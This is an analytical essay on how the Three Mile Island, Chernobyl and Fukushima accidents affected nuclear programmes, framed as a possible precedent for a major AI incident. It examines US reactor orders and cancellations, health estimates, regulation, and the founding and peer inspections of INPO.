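# How single reactor accidents changed national nuclear programmes, and whether one AI incident could do the same

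## What happened in the three accidents, and what counts as changing an industry's course?

The three best-known nuclear power accidents are Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. People often say that Three Mile Island stopped reactor building in the United States, Chernobyl led Italians to vote against nuclear power, and Fukushima led Germany to close its reactors. If one accident can redirect a technology, one incident might do the same to artificial intelligence (AI), and nuclear power is the obvious precedent to check.

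### How a reactor works

In the core of a power reactor, uranium atoms split and give off heat. A coolant, usually water, carries the heat away, and the resulting steam drives a turbine. The fuel sits in long metal tubes that keep the radioactive products of the splitting out of the coolant. Operators can stop the splitting within seconds, but they cannot stop the radioactive material that has built up in the fuel from decaying and giving off more heat. This decay heat is a few per cent of full power at first and fades over days and months, so a reactor needs pumps and water long after shutdown. If cooling fails, the water boils off and the fuel overheats and melts. This is called a meltdown, or a partial meltdown if only some of the fuel melts. The harm depends largely on what radioactive material gets past the remaining barriers, the last of which, in most designs, is the containment, a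 gas-tight shell around the reactor.

### The three accidents

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. The reactor shut down automatically. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to release it but then stuck open. Instruments in the control room indicated that the valve had closed, so the operators did not know they were losing coolant. They had no gauge for the water level over the core and relied on the level in a connected tank, which looked high. They cut back the emergency cooling water to keep that tank from filling up, and switched off the main coolant pumps because they had begun to vibrate. The water dropped below the top of the core, and part of the fuel melted. The fullest short account is the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear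 Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses and inspects American civilian reactors.

Very little radiation got out. The two million or so people around the plant received an average of about 0.01 millisieverts (mSv, a unit of radiation dose) above the natural background, roughly a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Someone standing at the site boundary throughout the accident would have received less than 1 mSv, and the natural background dose there is about 1 mSv a year. Studies by federal agencies, the state and several universities found no detectable health effects. More than 100,000 residents still left the area, according to *Panic at Three Mile Island*, an article on the engineering history wiki ETHW, and most were home by 4 April. The accident is rated 5 on the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES), which runs from 1 to 7, with each step representing a roughly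 tenfold rise in severity.

Chernobyl was rated 7, the top of the scale. On 26 April 1986 the operators of its fourth reactor were running it at low power in an unstable state. Design flaws let the power surge out of control, and steam explosions destroyed the reactor and wrecked the building around it. The Soviet design had no containment like the one that held at Three Mile Island. Radioactive material escaped for about ten days and spread over the whole northern hemisphere. Iodine-131 and caesium-137 did most of the harm to the public, according to UNSCEAR's *Health effects due to radiation from the Chernobyl accident* (2011), a review by the United Nations committee on the effects of atomic radiation. Iodine-131 loses half its activity every eight days but collects in the thyroid gland, while caesium-137 takes 30 years to lose half its activity and stays in the soil. The authorities evacuated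 116,000 people and relocated another 230,000 in later years, according to UN News' *UN issues landmark health report on Chernobyl*.

Two workers died in the immediate aftermath. Another 134 plant staff and emergency workers developed acute radiation sickness, which killed 28 of them. By 2005 doctors had also diagnosed more than 6,000 thyroid cancers among people exposed as children or adolescents, and 15 of these patients had died. UNSCEAR attributes a substantial fraction of the cancers to milk contaminated with radioactive iodine. The Soviet authorities took no prompt measures against the contaminated milk.

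Any larger death toll is a projection. A cancer caused by radiation looks like any other cancer, and the extra cases are too few to detect in national statistics. Forecasters therefore estimate the doses people received and multiply them by a risk per unit of dose, derived mainly from data on survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan. They usually assume that risk is proportional to dose, even at very low doses. The lowest well-known figure, up to 4,000 deaths, comes from the United Nations' *Chernobyl* (2005), a press release on the work of more than 100 scientists. A World Health Organization study soon afterwards estimated up to 9,000. Cardis, Krewski and colleagues (2006), in *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe*, estimated about 16,000 deaths by 2065, with an uncertainty interval from 6,700 to 38,000.

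Much of the difference between the estimates comes from which people they include. The figure of 4,000 covers some 600,000 clean-up workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated zones. The 9,000 covers about six million people, and the 16,000 covers 570 million across 40 European countries. This largest group received an average of 0.5 mSv over twenty years, compared with about 20 mSv from natural sources, so the largest total depends heavily on the assumption about very small doses.

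Campaigners' estimates are higher. A 2016 report by Ian Fairlie predicted 40,000 deaths, according to a summary by the anti-nuclear group WISE International. Fairlie multiplied a collective dose of 400,000 person-sieverts (the average dose times the number of people) by a risk of 0.1 fatal cancers per person-sievert. The averages that Cardis and colleagues used imply a collective dose nearer 300,000 person-sieverts and a risk only a little over half of Fairlie's, so the difference in risk explains more of the gap than the difference in dose. Greenpeace (2006) used cancer statistics from Belarus to estimate 93,000 deaths. This looks like the weakest estimate, because cancer registrations were already rising across Europe before 1986, and Cardis and colleagues attributed the steeper rise in contaminated regions mainly to better registration and diagnosis. UNSCEAR declined to project a total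 because it considered the uncertainties at low doses unacceptable. For Europe as a whole, 16,000 deaths is probably the most defensible single estimate, give or take a factor of about two and a half, but only if very small doses carry a proportionate risk.

At Fukushima, the operating reactors shut down when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck on 11 March 2011. The tsunami then knocked out the power for their cooling systems, and decay heat melted the fuel in three reactors. Hydrogen from the overheating cores exploded. The government ordered everyone within 3 km to leave that night and everyone within 20 km to leave the next day. It told people between 20 and 30 km away to stay indoors, and over the following months it evacuated further areas where the dose might exceed 20 mSv in a year. The accident released about a tenth as much iodine-131 as Chernobyl and a fifth as much caesium-137, according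 to UNSCEAR's *Levels and effects of radiation exposure due to the accident*, and around 80 per cent of the airborne caesium came down in the Pacific.

Fukushima is also rated 7 on INES. In nearly every group of evacuees, adults received on average less than about 4 mSv in the first year. Evacuation spared some groups up to 40 mSv, while people in several others received about as much as they would have by staying. Ten years after the accident, the UN Information Service (2021) reported that no harm to residents' health directly attributable to radiation had been documented, and that any future cancers caused by radiation were unlikely to be discernible. These findings cover only radiation, because UNSCEAR has no mandate to assess the harm done by the evacuation itself, which was worst among frail patients moved out of hospitals and nursing homes, or the distress of people who lost homes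 and livelihoods.

| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 1979 | April 1986 | March 2011 |
| INES level | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Reactors with core damage | 1 (partial meltdown) | 1 (destroyed) | 3 |
| Iodine-131 released to air, in petabecquerels | Very little | About 1,760 | 100 to 500 |
| Average dose | 0.01 mSv (2 million people nearby) | 66 mSv (600,000 most exposed people) | Mostly under 4 mSv in the first year (adult evacuees) |
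| People who left | Over 100,000, most for about a week | About 350,000 | Everyone within 20 km, and some areas beyond |
| Early deaths among workers | None | 2 in the immediate aftermath, 28 from radiation sickness | None from radiation |
| Projected cancer deaths | None detectable | 4,000 to 93,000 | Too few to discern |

Three Mile Island and Chernobyl have little in common beyond a ruined core, and reactions to the accidents did not follow the harm done. If they had, Three Mile Island would have been treated as an expensive industrial accident, and Chernobyl would have had a far larger effect than the other two accidents in every country. How much an accident changed therefore has to be judged by what companies and governments did afterwards, not by the harm it caused.

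### Which stage to count

Reactors take so long to build that the same accident can look decisive or irrelevant depending on what one counts. A project begins when an electricity company orders a reactor. Walker and Wellock (2010) explain in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that, under a 1954 law, a company in the United States then needed two permissions: a construction permit, which regulators could grant before the final safety data existed, and later a licence to load fuel and operate the finished plant. Construction starts between the permit and the licence, and statisticians usually date it from the first concrete poured for the reactor building. Grid connection, when the plant first delivers electricity, comes after the operating licence. A company can cancel at any point before grid connection, which costs very little if construction has not begun and an enormous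 amount if the reactor is half built.

Suppose a country orders five reactors a year and each takes eight years to build. If a reactor melts down somewhere in year 10 and orders stop at once, five new plants a year will still join the grid until year 18, so a count of grid connections will not show the change for eight years. Now suppose orders had already stopped in year 5 because demand for electricity had weakened. Connections would hold steady until year 13 and then collapse. On a chart of connections, the accident in year 10 would appear to have caused the collapse, although companies had stopped ordering reactors five years before it.

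Cancellation dates can mislead, because a company that has lost faith in a project may wait years to cancel it, until an accident gives it a public reason. Orders are the best guide to what buyers thought at the time, though some were never very firm. Construction starts are better evidence that someone had committed substantial money.

An accident can also stop a plant more slowly, by raising its costs, without any government deciding to stop it. Blandford and May (2012) point out in *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”* that so much of the cost of nuclear power comes before a plant generates any electricity that anyone who can delay construction has considerable leverage. Regulators, lenders and citizens who contest licences can all cause such delays. After an accident, new safety rules can add years of work to a half-built reactor while interest builds up on the debt, until the owner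 abandons it.

### Building, closing, regulating, operating

"Turning away from nuclear power" can mean halting construction or closing working reactors. A country that stops building keeps its existing reactors and avoids the cost of new ones. Closing a working reactor takes much more political will, because the country must write off a plant whose main cost has already been paid and replace the electricity it produced. A government can do either temporarily, through a moratorium (a halt by law or decree), or permanently, through a phase-out (a legal schedule for closing every reactor in the country). A halt to building need not lead to closures. At Three Mile Island itself, the undamaged reactor next to the wrecked one did not close permanently until September 2019, forty years after the accident.

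Regulation can change a great deal while the number of reactors stays the same. After the 1979 accident, the NRC tightened its requirements for equipment and operator training, made plants report significant events immediately, and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. It had won authority for resident inspectors in 1977, so the accident expanded an existing inspector programme.

Operators can also change how they run their plants without waiting for a rule. In 1979, after Three Mile Island, American companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. These changes are the hardest to see from outside, and they tend to be selective. Blandford and May compared the lessons that reviewers drew from accidents with what the industry then did. They found that companies more often adopted steps that also made plants run more efficiently, such as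 standardised procedures, than steps that cost money immediately to guard against an uncertain disaster, such as better flood defences.

### Three tests of an accident's effect

Whether an accident changed a programme depends on what would have happened without the accident. Nobody can observe that, but three checks help narrow it down.

Judging an accident's effect starts with the trend in reactor orders before it. If orders were already falling, the accident accounts only for any decline beyond what that trend would have produced. It is hard to decide which trend to extend, and how far. A slump in orders might have deepened without the accident, or it might have ended with the next economic recovery, and the estimate of the accident's effect depends on which we assume.

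A second check is whether the policy predates the accident. After a disaster, governments sometimes carry out policies they had already chosen, perhaps faster or with less opposition. Germany, for instance, passed a nuclear phase-out law nine years before Fukushima, so the accident cannot account for all of its closures after 2011. An accident may still explain the timing of a policy it did not cause.

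The remaining check is to compare countries. Every government heard about each accident within days, so where one country stopped its nuclear programme and a similar country continued, the accident alone cannot explain the difference. Some local condition, such as a weak industry or an approaching election, must also have mattered. The year after Fukushima, Blandford and May counted more than sixty reactors under construction worldwide. Reactors take years to build, so nearly all of these must have been started before the tsunami. The count is good evidence that builders continued existing projects, but not that anyone still wanted to start new ones.

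However, if an accident made every government a little more cautious, comparing countries would miss the effect, because none would be unaffected. Each accident also affected countries differently. Only one country had the wrecked reactor each time, and Chernobyl's fallout landed on some countries and largely missed others. An accident may also end a programme that was already in trouble but would have survived either the trouble or the accident alone. Asking which was the real cause is then less useful than asking how strong the programme was the day before the accident.

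## Did Three Mile Island stop reactor construction in the United States?

At the end of 1978, three months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the United States had 70 reactors licensed to run and another 125 on order or under construction. Nobody ordered another for the next quarter of a century. Many people blame the accident, saying that it turned the public against nuclear power and led to safety rules that made reactors too slow and too expensive to build. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, argue that the accident halted the growth of the American fleet, and they estimate that more nuclear power could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths. They start from a goal of 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, but by the time of the accident American companies had ordered only 259 reactors and had already cancelled 53 of them.

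### Orders collapsed before the accident

The figures below come from the *Annual Energy Review 2003*, compiled by the Energy Information Administration, the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy. A full-power licence allows a finished reactor to run normally.

| Year | Orders | Cancellations | Construction permits | Full-power licences | Licensed reactors at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
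| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 27 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 14 | 15 | 42 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 23 | 15 | 55 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 9 | 2 | 57 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 7 | 63 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 4 | 67 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 13 | 4 | 70 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 69 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 2 | 71 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 75 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 4 | 78 |
| 1983–86 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 23 | 101 |
| 1987–90 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 112 |

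Reactor orders fell from 42 in 1973 to 4 in 1975, and companies placed only 13 in the four years before the accident. The accident cannot have caused a collapse that was over by 1975. At most, it ended the remaining orders, which averaged about three a year.

Construction permits alone suggest a different conclusion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued 13 in 1978, two in 1979 and none after that. Permits come years after orders, so a fall was due around then even without the accident. In *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, Benson (2022) calculated that regulators took an average of 33 months to decide on applications filed after July 1971. Still, the drop to zero was abrupt. About three dozen reactors on order had no permit at the start of 1979, and only two received one. Benson found no applications that the NRC had rejected, only ones that companies had withdrawn.

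Companies eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, according to both Koomey and Hultman's *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (2011) and the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power* (2006). These included 28 reactors ordered in 1974 and 13 ordered from 1975 to 1978. The cancellations are weaker evidence against the accident's influence than they seem, because some of the projects were still active in March 1979 and the accident may have contributed to their cancellation.

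Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, found that 40 per cent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. The official figures are similar, with 53 of 124 cancellations (43 per cent) made by the end of 1978.

However, the early cancellations were much cheaper than the later ones. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) covers the 100 reactors that companies cancelled between 1972 and 1982. Of the 52 cancelled before 1979, only six had permission to begin work on the site, and none had begun construction. Of the 48 cancelled from 1979 to 1982, half had permission and 18 were under construction, the most advanced of them 27 per cent complete. Some of this shift would have happened anyway, because few new orders were coming in and the projects left to cancel were further along each year, but a company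 needs a stronger reason to abandon a reactor it has started building than to cancel an order.

Companies also began cancelling reactors at a higher rate. Between 1975 and 1978, they cancelled 37 of the 179 reactors that were unfinished at some point in those years, or 21 per cent. Over the next four years they cancelled 48 of the remaining 125, or 38 per cent. At the earlier rate they would have cancelled about 26. The accident is an obvious possible cause of the roughly 20 additional cancellations, though not the only one.

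The United States kept finishing reactors for more than a decade after the accident, but it had no new ones to start. Of the 125 unfinished reactors, 51 received full-power licences, companies cancelled 71, and three stalled indefinitely. One of those three, Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, got its licence in October 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026). American reactors generated more than twice as much electricity in 1990 as in 1978.

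### Why the orders dried up

An electricity company has to order a nuclear plant about ten years before it needs the power, so it relies on a forecast of demand. From about 1960 to the early 1970s, American electricity consumption grew by about 7 per cent a year, which doubles demand in ten years, and forecasters expected that growth to continue. Then the Arab oil embargo of 1973 pushed up fuel prices, and growth fell to around 3 per cent, which raises demand by only a third in ten years. Companies that had planned to double their capacity needed only about a third of the new plants they had expected.

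They were slow to accept this. In 1975, the industry's regional ten-year forecasts were still for peak demand to grow by 4.6 to 8.3 per cent a year. By 1981 the range had fallen to 1.8 to 4.2 per cent. Each downward revision made more reactors unnecessary, which helps explain why the cancellations continued for so long. The industry also had too many power stations. Companies normally aim to have 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than they need at peak demand, but Koomey and Hultman calculated that the margin reached 35 per cent in 1975 and stayed between 30 and 41 per cent until at least 1984.

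Power companies also found it harder to finance new plants. Regulators generally let them charge customers for a plant only once it produced electricity, so they had to find the money to build it first. The share of their capital that came from outside investors rose from 30 per cent in 1965 to 53 per cent in 1980. Over the same period, the share of companies with solid credit ratings fell from 89 to 37 per cent in one sample. Interest rates peaked at about 20 per cent between 1979 and 1981. The peak had nothing to do with the accident but came at around the same time, so their effects are very hard to separate.

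Companies cancelled 100 reactors but only 39 units burning coal, oil or gas over the same years, even though lower demand and scarce money should have hurt every kind of power station. Reactors were more exposed because they cost more and took longer to build, and they had also lost much of their price advantage. The Energy Information Administration estimated in 1982 that a new reactor opening in 1995 would be significantly cheaper than a coal plant only in New England and the South Atlantic states. Reactor costs had been rising fast since before the accident. Companies had rushed to build ever larger reactors before they had much experience with the previous ones, and they started building some with as little as 10 per cent of the design complete.

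*Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics, Fukushima Reignites the Never-Ending Debate* (Cooper, 2012) reports that power companies added more fossil-fuel capacity during the 1970s and 1980s than they cancelled in nuclear capacity. They evidently still needed some new power stations but preferred not to make them nuclear.

Regulators had also become more demanding well before 1979. Until the mid-1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Benson describes a "uranium triangle" of electricity companies, the AEC and a sympathetic congressional committee, which environmental groups and ambitious politicians broke up during the 1970s. In July 1971 a federal court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the AEC had to assess each reactor's environmental effects for itself. Reactor licensing stopped for 18 months. Public hearings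 on emergency cooling then embarrassed the AEC, and in 1974 Congress split it, giving safety to the new NRC and research to a separate agency.

Benson puts the turning point at about 1970 rather than at the split, though the split is an obvious date. Reviews of construction permits took 14 months on average for permits issued before the Calvert Cliffs ruling and 40 months for applications pending when the court ruled. Reviews for operating licences lengthened from 21 to 46 months on the same comparison. The ruling cannot be the whole reason, because reviews of construction permits had been getting longer since the late 1960s.

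Some states had turned against new reactors too. In 1976 California banned new nuclear sites until the federal government worked out what to do with spent fuel. The law contributed to the cancellation of four reactors, two of them in 1978.

The Energy Information Administration listed lower demand forecasts as a reason for cancelling 52 of the 100 reactors, financial trouble for 44, changing or uncertain regulation for 38, and cheaper alternatives for 18. Most cancellations had more than one reason. The companies supplied many of these explanations, and they had some incentive to blame events outside their control, because state regulators let them recover only money they had spent prudently. But the General Accounting Office, the federal auditor, came to much the same view. Its *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), which covers power stations of all kinds, lists slower growth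 in demand first, then financing, then slow and uncoordinated regulation, and then doubts about the acceptability of nuclear power.

### What the accident added

Two weeks after the accident, President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. Its October 1979 report was damaging because it found failures beyond a single company. According to Sarkar (2022), in *Nuclear Reaganomics*, the commission found that a similar incident had occurred at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which made both reactors, and an NRC inspector had understood that such an incident could lead to a serious accident. Two of the engineers had warned their superiors in writing, but the company had sent no guidance to Three Mile Island. The commission thought the accident would very probably not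 have happened if the manufacturer, the NRC or the electricity companies had acted on the warnings.

If the whole system had failed to pass on a warning, every plant was suspect. The commission called for fundamental changes in both the industry and the NRC. The companies responded by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for about ten months while its staff dealt with the accident and reviewed the rules. It resumed allowing fuel loading and low-power tests in February 1980 but did not issue a full-power licence until that August, to North Anna 2 in Virginia. Walker and Wellock count more than 40 other full-power licences over the following nine years.

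Besides the stricter training and the resident inspectors at every plant, the NRC now required its staff to consider small faults that operators could make worse, as at Three Mile Island. They had previously concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. The NRC also set up an office to study malfunctions across all plants, so that it would not miss another warning like the one at Davis-Besse. Its most disruptive new rule required an evacuation plan for everyone within ten miles of a reactor, and it applied to plants under construction as well as those already running.

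If refits to meet the new rules caused serious delay, reactors that already had most of their pipes and cables in place in 1979 should have been delayed most. Koomey and Hultman found a pattern like this. The shortest construction time was about five years for reactors begun between 1966 and 1972. It rose sharply for those begun in 1973, peaked for those begun in 1974 and then fell. They call this suggestive but not conclusive. Another explanation is that companies with too much capacity had good reason to build slowly. Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner, argued in January 1980 that weaker demand was a major cause of the difficulties with long projects like these.

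### The price of waiting

Suppose a company has finished a reactor and owes $2 billion on it at 12 per cent interest. It can't sell electricity until it gets a licence, so it adds the interest to the debt. It owes $2.24 billion after one year, $2.51 billion after two and $2.81 billion after three. The delay alone has raised the reactor's cost by 40 per cent. Even a ten-month wait, the length of the licensing pause, would add about $200 million. At 6 per cent interest, three years would raise the debt to only $2.38 billion, so slow licensing added much more to costs when interest rates were high.

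The company is still better off opening the reactor if electricity sales will more than cover the running costs, because it owes the $2.81 billion either way. Delay threatens a reactor more in the early stages, when the company can still avoid most of the spending. The longer the expected wait, the more interest the company will owe on the remaining work before the plant earns anything, and the harder it becomes to find lenders. A company that cancelled could also start recovering what it had spent through higher electricity prices, while one that postponed had to wait. The Energy Information Administration estimated that customers and taxpayers bore the great majority of the cost of cancelled reactors. Companies considering new orders could see all of this happening to other companies.

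A rule that the NRC adopted after Three Mile Island, requiring an evacuation plan, delayed the Shoreham plant on Long Island, New York. The Long Island Lighting Company received its construction permit in 1973, and by 1985 the plant had taken 12 years and $4.2 billion, according to Lanouette in *Atomic Energy, 1945–1985*. It then needed an evacuation plan, but the NRC could not force state and local governments to take part in planning, so they could obstruct a plant by refusing. Governor Mario Cuomo said that nobody could evacuate Long Island in a major accident, and New York State would not join in planning or drills. At 10 per cent interest, another four years of waiting would add nearly $2 billion to a $4.2 billion debt. The NRC granted a full-power licence in April 1989. The reactor shut down two months later and never restarted, because the company had agreed not to run it in return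 for concessions from the state.

The accident probably did more to stop Shoreham than any other American reactor, because the evacuation rule gave the plant's opponents a new veto. But Shoreham was still unfinished when the accident happened, six years after it got its construction permit, and the rule did not always stop a plant from opening. At Seabrook in New Hampshire, part of the ten-mile zone lay in Massachusetts, whose governor also refused to cooperate, largely because of Chernobyl. In 1988 the NRC decided that it could accept a company's own plan where a state would not help, on the assumption that officials would do their best in a real emergency. Seabrook got its licence in 1990, 17 years after its owners applied for a construction permit, and it cost more than $6 billion.

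### Did regulation become harsher because of the accident?

Shoreham and Seabrook are extreme cases. For reactors in general, one rough measure of regulatory change is the number of guides that AEC and NRC staff published to explain what they expected of designers and builders. Benson found that new guides peaked at 36 in 1973 and revisions at 30 in 1978, and that both slowed from 1979. The count gives minor clarifications and major new demands equal weight, and the slowdown may only mean that NRC staff were too busy with the accident to write guides. Still, it suggests that the rules were already changing before the accident in March 1979.

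Benson also used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, to study what slowed licensing. For 122 reactors, he compared the time from application to operating licence with the number of documents the state government filed in the case, the number of times the company had to amend its safety report, and features such as the reactor's size. Reviews were about 9 per cent longer when the state filed substantially more documents than average (one standard deviation more), a result on the edge of statistical significance. Among the 43 reactors whose owners applied in 1975 or later, the same increase in documents was associated with a 31 per cent longer review. Across the whole sample, a similar increase in safety report amendments was associated with a 29 per cent longer review.

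These results fit the idea that states learned to obstruct reactors, but they cannot be used to measure the accident's effect. Benson compared reactors only with others whose owners had applied in the same year, to remove anything that changed over time. This also removes most of the effect of an accident that disrupted every pending application at once. Nor does he claim to have shown cause and effect. Perhaps his most interesting finding is that a reactor whose review took 10 per cent longer reported about 4 per cent fewer safety incidents a month once it was running, which suggests that the extra time was not entirely wasted.

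Cooper tested the accident's effect more directly. He collected data on 251 reactors, nearly all that American companies had planned, and used about two dozen variables to explain whether a company finished a reactor, how long it took and how much it cost. The variables included the number of safety rules in force, the fines the NRC had imposed, interest rates and the growth of electricity demand in the reactor's state. Stricter regulation was associated with a lower chance of completion, longer construction and higher costs. Faster growth in demand raised the chance of completion. With these factors in the model, reactors were still less likely to be finished after Three Mile Island. The model accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in whether companies finished their reactors.

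This is the best statistical evidence that the accident did damage beyond the trends already under way. I would not put too much weight on the 91 per cent, though. Safety rules accumulated steadily while demand weakened and cancellations mounted, and almost any series that rose through the 1970s would appear to explain a lot. A before-and-after variable also picks up everything else that changed around 1979, including the second oil shock and the industry's worsening credit.

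The Energy Information Administration found that companies cancelling reactors blamed regulation about equally often throughout 1972 to 1982. If the accident had set off a wave of cancellations through regulation, they should have blamed it more often after 1979. The only reason that became more common was that alternatives had become cheaper. That reason may partly reflect the accident, since refits and delays were part of what made reactors expensive.

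### How much of the halt the accident explains

The best argument that the accident was decisive is that reactor orders might otherwise have recovered in the 1980s. Sarkar points out that the industry had used the 1973 oil shock to promote nuclear power, but could not do the same when oil prices rose again during the Iranian revolution, because the accident had just happened. In one survey, opponents of new reactors outnumbered supporters for the first time. In 1989, GAO reported that electricity companies were not ordering reactors because of high costs and strong public opposition, even though the Department of Energy expected the country to need new capacity by the end of the century.

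A recovery in orders was doubtful, at least before the late 1980s. The first oil shock had not led to a lasting boom in orders, and both oil shocks slowed the growth in electricity demand. The industry already had far more capacity than it needed. A 1978 law had also opened the electricity business to independent generators, and in the competitive markets that followed, investors bore the risk of cost overruns that companies had previously passed on to customers.

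Reactor orders stayed at zero even when the industry had supporters in government. Ronald Reagan won the presidency in 1980 with the help of advisers from Bechtel, the engineering company that had won most of the contracts to build American reactors. A Bechtel executive who had circulated a plan for getting the nuclear industry "back on its feet" became deputy secretary of energy. In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, described nuclear power as an option that no electricity company would seriously consider. It gave the example of a reactor in Washington State whose owner had stopped work after spending $2.1 billion and building 60 per cent of the plant.

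Koomey and Hultman add that France, Germany and Britain also had rising costs and delays without an accident like Three Mile Island. They conclude that the other causes together affected the chance of new orders more than the accident did. Koomey (2013) answers no in *Was Three Mile Island the main driver of US nuclear power's decline?* Sarkar similarly concludes that the accident worsened the troubles of an industry that was already struggling. Even some of the industry's opponents saw it that way at the time. In *Nuclear Power*, Komanoff (2026), who now campaigns for more reactors, recalls telling a huge anti-nuclear rally in May 1979 that nuclear power was finished. He had been documenting its worsening economics for years and expected the accident to add new costs.

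I think this view is right about orders. The accident explains almost none of the fall from 42 orders a year to two, and it probably made little difference to orders in the early 1980s, when companies had no use for more reactors. It had more effect on reactors that were already ordered. The earlier trend does not explain about 20 of the cancellations between 1979 and 1982. Record interest rates also contributed to these, so my guess is that the accident caused between five and fifteen of them, and added years of delay and billions of dollars in costs at many of the 51 reactors that companies finished. Its effect in the late 1980s is much harder to judge. By then some environmentalists were becoming more favourable to nuclear power as an answer to acid rain and global warming, and manufacturers had safer designs to sell, but the public also remembered Chernobyl, a far worse accident.

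## How did American nuclear operators begin to police one another?

Three Mile Island changed how companies ran their reactors more quickly than it changed the number of reactors. By the end of 1979, the companies that operated American reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), though no law required them to. INPO, a non-profit organisation in Atlanta, inspects their plants, grades them and shows the grades to all of their chief executives.

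### Why careful companies needed the worst one to improve

Before the accident at Three Mile Island, reactor owners had little to do with one another. Many executives managed a nuclear plant much as they would a coal plant, watching its output and leaving the rest to their staff. According to Blandford and May, relief valves like the one that stuck open in the accident had failed eleven times before, but the companies that knew had not told the rest of the industry.

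The accident showed that one company's mistake could ruin the others. Suppose that 69 of the country's 70 reactors each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown each year, and that one badly run reactor has a 1 in 100 chance. The chance of a meltdown somewhere is then about 1.7 per cent a year, and the bad reactor accounts for more than half of it. A careful company that halves the risk at its own reactor lowers the total by only 0.005 percentage points. If it helps bring the bad reactor up to the standard of the rest, the total falls by about one percentage point, roughly 200 times as much.

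Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), traces INPO to this shared danger. He interviewed more than a hundred people about the industry's appalling safety practices before the accident and the system that replaced them, which he calls "communitarian regulation". Under this system, the companies agree among themselves on how a responsible operator behaves and put pressure on any member that falls short, whereas in ordinary regulation an outside agency writes the rules and punishes companies that break them. INPO still appeals to the same shared interest on its *Member Services* page, which describes an industry in which "the reputation of one affects the reputation of many".

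A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide problems. After the accident, the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and the case began to expose poor practices at both companies. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), they settled abruptly because other reactor owners wanted to avoid more bad publicity. INPO let the owners criticise one another severely in private.

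Blandford and May date the creation of the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to two weeks after the accident, though it formally began only in December 1979. An industry paper from the planning stage, the *Discussion Paper on the Establishment of an Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, proposed common benchmarks, independent evaluations and an exchange of operating experience. In October 1979 the Kemeny commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, which would go beyond what the rules required.

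Fear alone might not have led operators to police one another. Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, gives much of the credit to Bill Lee of Duke Power, whom he calls the industry's single strong leader, and to an ultimatum that made INPO membership mandatory. Ellis, a retired admiral who used to run INPO, thinks it matters that its chief executive comes from outside the industry. Its first head, Eugene Wilkinson, was also a retired admiral and had served in the nuclear navy, which had an outstanding safety record.

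### How INPO inspects and ranks plants

The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the commission's 2011 report, describes INPO as having about 400 employees and a $99 million budget, and covering 104 reactors at 66 sites. Each company paid according to how many reactors it owned. INPO matched industry salaries, so it could hire inspectors who knew as much about reactors as the people they inspected.

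Every two years, a team of about 20 people carried out a major inspection of each site. A third of them were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from power companies for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other companies who joined for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site, where they observed maintenance and watched operators deal with emergencies in a simulator. Writing and reviewing the report took another week or two. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want managers to aim only at ticking every box. The borrowed inspectors took what they had learned at other plants back to their own companies.

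The plant's managers had to say what they would do about each problem. INPO also gave the site a grade from 1 (best) to 5. About 40 per cent of sites got a 1 and most of the others a 2, while 10 to 15 per cent (seven to ten sites) got a 3 or 4. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

Each year, usually in November, INPO's president met the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them the grade of every site. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. A chief executive might ignore a critical report from his own staff, but he would find it much harder to ignore 25 people who ran the same kind of plant and whose businesses he was endangering. They could also offer to lend him staff.

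INPO gave the grades only to chief executives and site managers. It posted lessons useful to other plants on a private website, without naming the plants they came from. It told the NRC about serious problems at particular plants, and the agency's resident inspectors had to read INPO's reports, though they could not keep copies. The grades still reached investors, who used them to assess electricity companies' shares, according to Blandford and May.

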